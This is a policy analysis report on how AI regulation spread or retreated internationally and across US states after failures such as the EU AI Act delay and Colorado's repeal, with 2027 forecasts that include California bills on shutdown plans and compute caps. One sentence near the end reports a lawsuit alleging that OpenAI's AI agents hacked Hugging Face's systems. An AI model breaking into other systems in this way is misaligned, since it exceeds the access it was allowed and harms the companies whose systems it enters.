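**Canada's** government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, and in 2023 proposed amendments to bring it closer to the EU's text. The bill lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, before the EU postponed its own Act, so the postponement did not cause this. That June the new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation, and doubted that rules would achieve much if the United States and China accepted no limits.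 His reasons were competition and how little one country can do alone, and he gave them while the EU's original dates still stood.

Brazil's bill is closer to the EU's Act. It bans some uses of AI, creates a high-risk tier, and gives rights to people affected by AI decisions, including a right to an explanation. Senators narrowed the bill before passing it by removing social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list, a year before the Commission proposed its delay. The lower house had not yet voted when the Commission made that proposal. The effect of the EU's decision on deputies would be hard to isolate, because they also faced a general election in October 2026 and a US trade investigation that began in July 2025 and covered Brazil's treatment of digital companies.

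Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use, asks companies to cooperate with the government, and sets no fines. Japan had decided against EU-style rules before the EU hesitated over its AI Act, so its law is not evidence that the EU's hesitation deterred other countries from adopting similar rules.

**Vietnam** is the only one of the five countries that passed its main law after the Commission's proposal. The law sorts systems by risk and took effect on March 1, 2026, with extra time for systems already in use. It passed three weeks after the proposal, which left legislators little time to redesign a nearly finished bill, so Vietnam's case shows only that the proposal did not stop a law that was about to pass.

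### Learning, competition and pressure from Washington

Because the high-risk rules had produced no results, governments could learn only about implementation, in particular that a law with a fixed date and no standards is hard to implement. South Korea's remark about international standards is consistent with having learned this, though it does not mention the EU.

The evidence for competition is stronger in the Korean case. Industry asked for a long grace period to protect what it called a "golden time" for Korean AI. DigiconAsia, a technology news site, reported warnings that smaller Korean firms might suspend their business or relocate, preferably to Japan because its rules are lighter and voluntary. Such warnings often come from people who want weaker rules, and the report gave no count of firms that had moved. Still, if the ministry feared losing companies to Japan, it had reason to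 hold back on fines regardless of what the EU did. The EU's delay then removed one argument for fines, since Korean companies could no longer be told that their European competitors faced stricter rules.

There is less evidence of American pressure, which would count as coercion, than of competition. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration described Korea's law only as a potential regulatory challenge for American companies. In October, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, asked for changes to the decree's rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments, but the ministry had already planned to suspend fines. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. The statement mentions network fees and online platforms, but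 not the AI law.

Some observers abroad believed the EU had been pressured into the delay. ARC WATCHING (2026), a bulletin from the research arm of the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, wrote that the Commission had acted out of consideration for large technology companies and the US government. In August 2025, President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The threat may have strengthened the case for a delay, but the EU's campaign to simplify its rules began before Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, EU leaders called in October 2024 for action on two reports about European competitiveness, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and in November for a "simplification revolution". Even so, a government that believes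 the EU gave in to Washington may expect the same pressure on its own law.

### Unworkable rules or late standards

The EU's official explanation, given in the amending regulation, is that delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected, and that keeping the 2026 date was no longer justified. The two missed deadlines support this account, and so does the Commission's first proposal, which would have started the rules once standards or guidance were ready.

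Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the fault lies in the Act itself, which overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems. In her view, the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave companies more time. If she is right, companies will face the same problem in December 2027, even if every standard is in place by then.

The two explanations overlap, since the standards may be late because the duties are hard to specify. Standards bodies have to turn broad duties, such as accuracy or human oversight, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check, for software as different as exam scoring and border control. The EU also changed the rules on machinery, staff training and the definition of a safety component, which suggests that late standards were not its only worry. But it kept the main high-risk duties and added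 new bans, which legislators would be unlikely to do if they had concluded that the Act was unworkable. The evidence so far supports the official explanation for the delay, but it does not show whether the duties are reasonable, because no company has yet had to meet them.

A government that accepts Raposo's reading would drop the high-risk tier or shorten its list of duties. A government that accepts the official reading could keep the EU's design and wait for the standards before setting a start date. South Korea had a similar problem even though it did not copy the EU's timetable. It published its transparency guideline the day before its law took effect, and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* still identified numerous implementation problems in July 2026. Employers were still waiting for the final rules on high-impact AI more than ten months after the law took effect.

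## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict

Other governments responded in different ways to nine visible failures, from California's blackouts to the EU's postponement of its AI rules. The table compares these cases and adds data breach notification laws, which spread without a failure, as a baseline. A salient harm is one the public notices, and it can come from the problem a law addresses, such as harm to children online, or from the policy itself, such as blackouts.

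| Case | Kind of failure | Outcome evidence | Salient harm | Replacement text ready | Outside pressure | Response elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity restructuring, California, 2000–01 | Poor results in operation | Yes | High, from the policy: blackouts, high bills | No | Power shortages across the West | Deterrence |
| Breach notification, California, 2002 | None | Little before 2011 | Moderate, from the problem: stolen data | Yes, California's law | Little | Spread, with changes |
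| Privacy bill, Washington, from 2019 | Bill never passed | No | Low | Yes, the Senate's version | Business lobbying | Persistence, using the Senate's version |
| Biometric law, Illinois, from 2019 | Huge claims in operation | On cost only | Low for the public | Yes, laws that only the attorney general enforces | Business lobbying | Reshaping, mostly chosen earlier |
| Privacy bill, Vermont, 2024 | Veto | No | Low | Yes, Connecticut's law | Neighbouring states' laws | Reshaping in Vermont, nothing clear elsewhere |
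| Social media laws, Arkansas and Ohio, from 2023 | Injunctions | No | High, from the problem: harm to children | No court-approved text until 2025 | NetChoice's lawsuits | Persistence, with some reshaping |
| AI Act, Colorado, 2024–26 | Delay, then repeal | No | Low | Yes, disclosure laws | Business lobbying; federal threats from late 2025 | Reshaping, mostly before the repeal |
| AI safety bill, California, 2024 | Veto | No | Moderate, from the problem: a possible catastrophe | Yes, from September 2025 | Business lobbying; federal threats from late 2025 | Reshaping |
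| AI Act, EU, 2025–26 | Delay | None on high-risk rules | Low | No | Competition; some American pressure | Persistence, mostly decided earlier |
| Hiring audits, New York City, from 2023 | Weak compliance in operation | Yes | Low | Yes, notice laws | Business lobbying | Nothing clear |

The table covers only nine failures, and they are not a random sample. They are prominent cases with well-documented aftermaths, mostly from American technology law, so failures that nobody noticed are missing. Electricity falls outside technology law and is included because other states famously backed away from restructuring. The table therefore can't show how common deterrence is.

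The cases are not independent either. Vermont's privacy law follows Connecticut's, which grew out of Washington's bill, and Colorado's AI Act came from a draft that legislators in several states shared. Some entries are also debatable, and it is easier to call a harm "low" after states have dropped the law that addressed it.

The five columns between the case and the response describe possible causes. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and nine failures can cover at most nine. Nine cases are too few to separate the causes statistically, so the best evidence comes from comparing cases that are alike in most other ways.

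### Do failures that hurt the public deter?

Of the three laws that failed in operation, only California's electricity plan led other governments to drop the idea, and only its failure hurt ordinary people. In New York City, researchers and the state comptroller documented poor compliance and weak enforcement, but there is little sign that their findings influenced legislators elsewhere. Evidence that a law works poorly may not be enough to deter legislators if voters have not felt the effects.

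Volden's welfare study is the main evidence that poor results can deter without a public crisis, because states abandoned failing work rules without any public alarm comparable to the blackouts. But those states already had the same rules, and the effect was stronger in professional legislatures. A state can also end an obscure welfare rule more quietly than a plan to reorganise its power industry. Poor results probably can have this effect, but mostly on officials who already follow the subject closely.

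The other six failures came before anyone had to comply with the rules in question. The failures of Vermont's privacy bill, Colorado's AI Act and California's AI safety bill led legislators to reshape their bills, but legislators kept much the same design after Washington's privacy bill failed, judges blocked the social media laws and the EU delayed its AI Act. None of the six made other governments give up on the problem entirely. That fits the illustrative calculation about risky bills, because none of these failures showed that a law would not work.

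Whether a law's failure seems to deter other states or lead them to reshape the idea also depends on how broadly the idea is defined. Other states reshaped the idea of regulating AI in hiring and lending, but they seem to have been deterred from the duty of care itself, since Colorado remains the only state to have enacted a broad one. General privacy laws similarly spread to 22 more states, none of which adopted a general right to sue. Failures before enforcement seem to discourage states from copying particular clauses much more than from regulating the subject at all.

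### Does a ready text favour reshaping?

All four cases of reshaping had a replacement text, and the failures without one led to deterrence or persistence. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a replacement text leads to reshaping, because people write such texts when they want to reshape a law. No replacement was available when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Wiener and the state's experts then spent a year writing one, so the text was partly a result of the decision to try again.

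New York gives a better test because its legislature acted before California's replacement bill became law. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 banned unreasonably risky releases, but in December, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Hochul insisted on wording that mostly matched California's. The state, the sponsors and the bill were the same, but another governor had now signed an alternative. President Trump also issued an executive order that month, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of California's law. But Hochul was reportedly choosing between California's text and a veto, which suggests that the bill might have died without that text.

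Washington's privacy bill fits the claim badly. The ready text was the failed bill itself, which other states used with modest changes. A ready text seems to help legislators do whatever they already want, and it favours reshaping only if it omits the clause that caused the trouble.

### Does a salient harm favour persistence?

The social media laws support this claim, but the electricity crisis appears to contradict it. The two harms had opposite effects on legislators because they came from different sources. Harm to children gave legislators a reason to keep trying, while the blackouts discouraged them from starting.

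Colorado offers the closest comparison, because its legislature repealed the duty of care in the state's AI Act but kept a similar duty to protect minors online. One obvious difference was who the victims were, but lobbying may have differed too, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the outcome.

Chatbot bills fit the same pattern, although they did not follow an earlier failure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced across the states in 2026. The organisation's 2025 survey found only 24 bills on high-risk AI or automated decisions.

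Legislators can also persist without a salient harm to point to. South Korea and Vietnam went ahead with laws resembling the EU's, although few people could have described the harm those laws were meant to prevent. The EU's delay gave them little reason to change course, because late standards caused it and the EU kept most of its rules. Legislators can persist either because they badly want a law or because the failure elsewhere is a weak argument against it.

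Illinois and the EU fit every explanation badly, because most of the responses came before the failure. Removing both cases would leave seven failures.

### Governors and judges

The kind of failure helps explain the difference between California's SB 1047 and the social media laws. A governor who vetoes a bill is usually still in office the next year, when the sponsors need a signature again. Legislators in California and Vermont gave up the clauses that had drawn the most opposition, and legislators in New York and Connecticut did the same under threat of a veto. After a court defeat, legislators in another state can hope for a different judge. That hope was reasonable for the social media laws, since appeals courts later sided with several states.

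Outside pressure only partly explains the outcomes, because it was present in nearly every case. Even a direct threat did not always work. When Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, Congress was still considering the moratorium on state AI laws, and a state that ignored it could have lost substantial federal money. In his signing message, Abbott noted this risk and said he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". HB 149 was already narrow by then, so he had less to lose if Congress overrode it.

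### How much of the retreat came from Colorado's repeal

Colorado's repeal does not explain the decisions in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut, because they all came before it. Critics had also raised objections before the repeal that did not depend on Colorado's law failing. Texas's first bill, HB 1709, required a new impact assessment within 90 days of any substantial modification to a high-risk system, as Colorado's Act did. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the complaint that a frontier language model changes in this way "almost monthly".

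Polis's critical letter of May 2024 was the only one of Colorado's earlier troubles that came before the decisions in Texas and Virginia. In Connecticut, Lamont threatened a veto before Polis wrote the letter.

The repeal also had little legislation left to deter, because none of the 24 bills on high-risk AI or automated decisions in 2025 became a new stand-alone law. The chance of another state enacting a broad duty-of-care law in 2027 is now about 10 percent, and might have been about 15 percent had Colorado kept its Act. Both figures are judgements. The repeal's longer-term effect could be larger, because other states won't have the evidence that enforcement in Colorado might have produced by 2028.

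The 2027 legislative sessions should give better evidence of influence than exists so far, because Colorado's 2026 replacement Act has distinctive wording, including its definition of automated decision-making technology. There is roughly a 75 percent chance that a 2027 bill in another state will have at least ten sentences that are 80 percent similar to sentences in the Act, the test used in the study of model bills. If states drop the duty of care but use unrelated wording, shared pressures will be a better explanation than Colorado's influence. Volden's results suggest that any reaction to the repeal should be strongest in Democratic states with professional legislatures.

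### Bills already filed for 2027

California legislators introduced several bills on frontier models on December 7, 2026, the first day of their new session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

AB 1, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and co-authored by the Assembly's speaker, would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, a close reading of two of the bills, the AI policy blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with real enforcement and embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company. The bill would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, so it would cover smaller models. It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones, as a catastrophic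 risk.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes much further. It would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among safety research, other research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. It would cap how much computing power companies could use to build more capable systems. The state's emergency services office could tighten those limits or delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

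These bills would bring back much of what California gave up after Newsom's veto. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability and yearly audits and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules. SB 53 contained none of these. AB 1 covers emergency shutdown as well as the evaluators, and SB 27's limits on computing power are stricter than anything in the vetoed bill. If either passes, the narrower approach California took after the veto will have lasted only about two years.

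The politics have changed since 2024. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom in January, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both bills. Mowshowitz writes that the bills carry out recommendations from a recent report by Newsom's administration, and in places go beyond it. He also thinks SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year ago.

Bonta argued that California should build on its existing AI safety laws because officials are finding more risks as they enforce those laws, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Doing so would be an early example of legislators using experience with an AI safety law in force. Separately, Bonta recently sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor models during testing and that its AI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

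Early filings elsewhere are less informative. *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026) reported that Texas legislators filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9 alone, on subjects from guns to education. Their 2027 session will be the first regular one since they passed HB 149. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* has already reopened the debate over that law, citing a critical national report on state AI laws.

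### Predictions for 2027

Predictions about the number of AI bills would be hard to check because trackers define AI bills differently. For 2025, Texas Policy Research cites more than 1,200, while MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* (2025) reports 1,093. Predictions about whether a state will enact a law with a particular provision are easier to check.

The probabilities below are rough judgements, not the output of a statistical model. Each covers January 1 to December 31, 2027. The last three columns show how the probability would change if one of three events happened before July.

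| Prediction | Now | Congress bars stricter state laws | A federal court blocks a frontier-model law | An AI incident kills many people or does massive damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state other than Colorado makes companies take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in at least three areas, such as hiring, lending and housing | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| A state outside California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois requires companies to tell people about AI's role in decisions such as hiring or lending | 75% | 55% | 70% | 75% |
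| At least five states enact laws requiring some chatbots to disclose that they are not human | 85% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| California adds outside evaluators or audits to SB 53 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| A state outside California, New York and Illinois requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks | 65% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| A state caps computing power for AI development, or lets an agency delay or block a frontier model | 20% | 5% | 15% | 45% |

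The "now" column already allows for the three events, which have chances of roughly 5, 10 and 15 percent respectively.

From 2024 to 2026, only the legislatures of Colorado and Virginia passed broad **duty-of-care bills**, and only Colorado's governor signed one. A bill is more likely to pass a single chamber than to become law, and there is about a 35 percent chance that a legislative chamber outside Colorado passes one in 2027. New Jersey's bill against disparate impact would count toward this forecast, because it is stricter than a duty of care.

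Legislators who want more than a notice will probably choose a narrower subject. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", and sent it to the governor. Its main rule would stop employers from disciplining or firing a worker based solely on an automated system's output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to corroborate the result, and the worker would get a notice afterwards. The bill deals with individual decisions and would not require the employer to look for patterns of discrimination.

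**Disclosure laws** should keep spreading. If about 100 chatbot bills are introduced again and pass at the 9 percent rate found in the survey of 2025 bills, about nine will become law. Notices about decisions have spread more slowly, so the chance that three or more new states require them is about 25 percent. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association that has often opposed such laws, reports bipartisan interest in AI regulation.

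**Frontier-model laws** have the most momentum. Three states have enacted one since September 2025, and the next state can base its law on a text that large developers already follow. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in similar form, but he strongly supports the bill, so his forecast should carry somewhat less weight. AB 1 could still change late, as SB 53 did when legislators removed its audit requirement a week before the final vote in 2025. A California bill introduced in 2027 can also wait until 2028.

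Federal policy may make AB 1's evaluators easier to accept. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. SB 53 was easier to pass because the major companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and a state audit rule could also be easier to pass if they already have auditors. But the federal policy could instead make a state rule harder to pass, because companies could argue that it duplicates the federal requirement.

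SB 27 is much less likely to succeed. Its caps would affect companies' central business, and California would be imposing them alone. If a developer trained its next model in another state, it would be hard to determine how far California's authority reaches.

### What would change the predictions

Federal preemption would have the largest effect, but it has become less likely. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms even if Congress writes a federal standard. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious federal bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Any of them would need President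 Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

A federal law that allowed stricter state laws would have a much smaller effect than the table shows for preemption. It might lower the chance of a fourth state law on frontier models from 65 to about 50 percent, because some legislators would see less need to act. Others would copy the federal text and add to it, as states did with California's breach notification law.

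**A court ruling** would matter most if it concerned compelled speech, since the frontier-model laws depend on making companies publish documents. Judging by the social media laws, a single injunction would probably not stop other states from legislating, though concern for children made legislators unusually determined in that case. States would more likely have companies send their frameworks to a regulator confidentially instead of publishing them. If an appeals court upheld one of the laws, the chance of a fourth state law would rise to about 75 percent. Hinkle's abortion study suggests that legislators would then copy the approved wording closely.

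A serious AI incident would help frontier-model bills far more than duty-of-care bills, unless the incident involved decisions about individuals. If an investigation showed that hiring or insurance software had wrongly rejected thousands of people, the chance of a broad duty-of-care law might rise from 10 to 20 percent. Most legislatures finish by early summer. An incident in August could still influence bills in California, where the legislature sits until September, but most other states would not respond until 2028.

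A different kind of failure, in which an AI law visibly hurts the public, would deter other states most. Suppose California passed SB 27 and its limit on computing power delayed a model that hospitals were relying on, or a major developer closed its offices there and blamed the law. Supporters could say the state had designed the cap badly, as defenders of electricity restructuring said of that policy in 2001. Legislators elsewhere would probably shelve their own bills before that argument ended.
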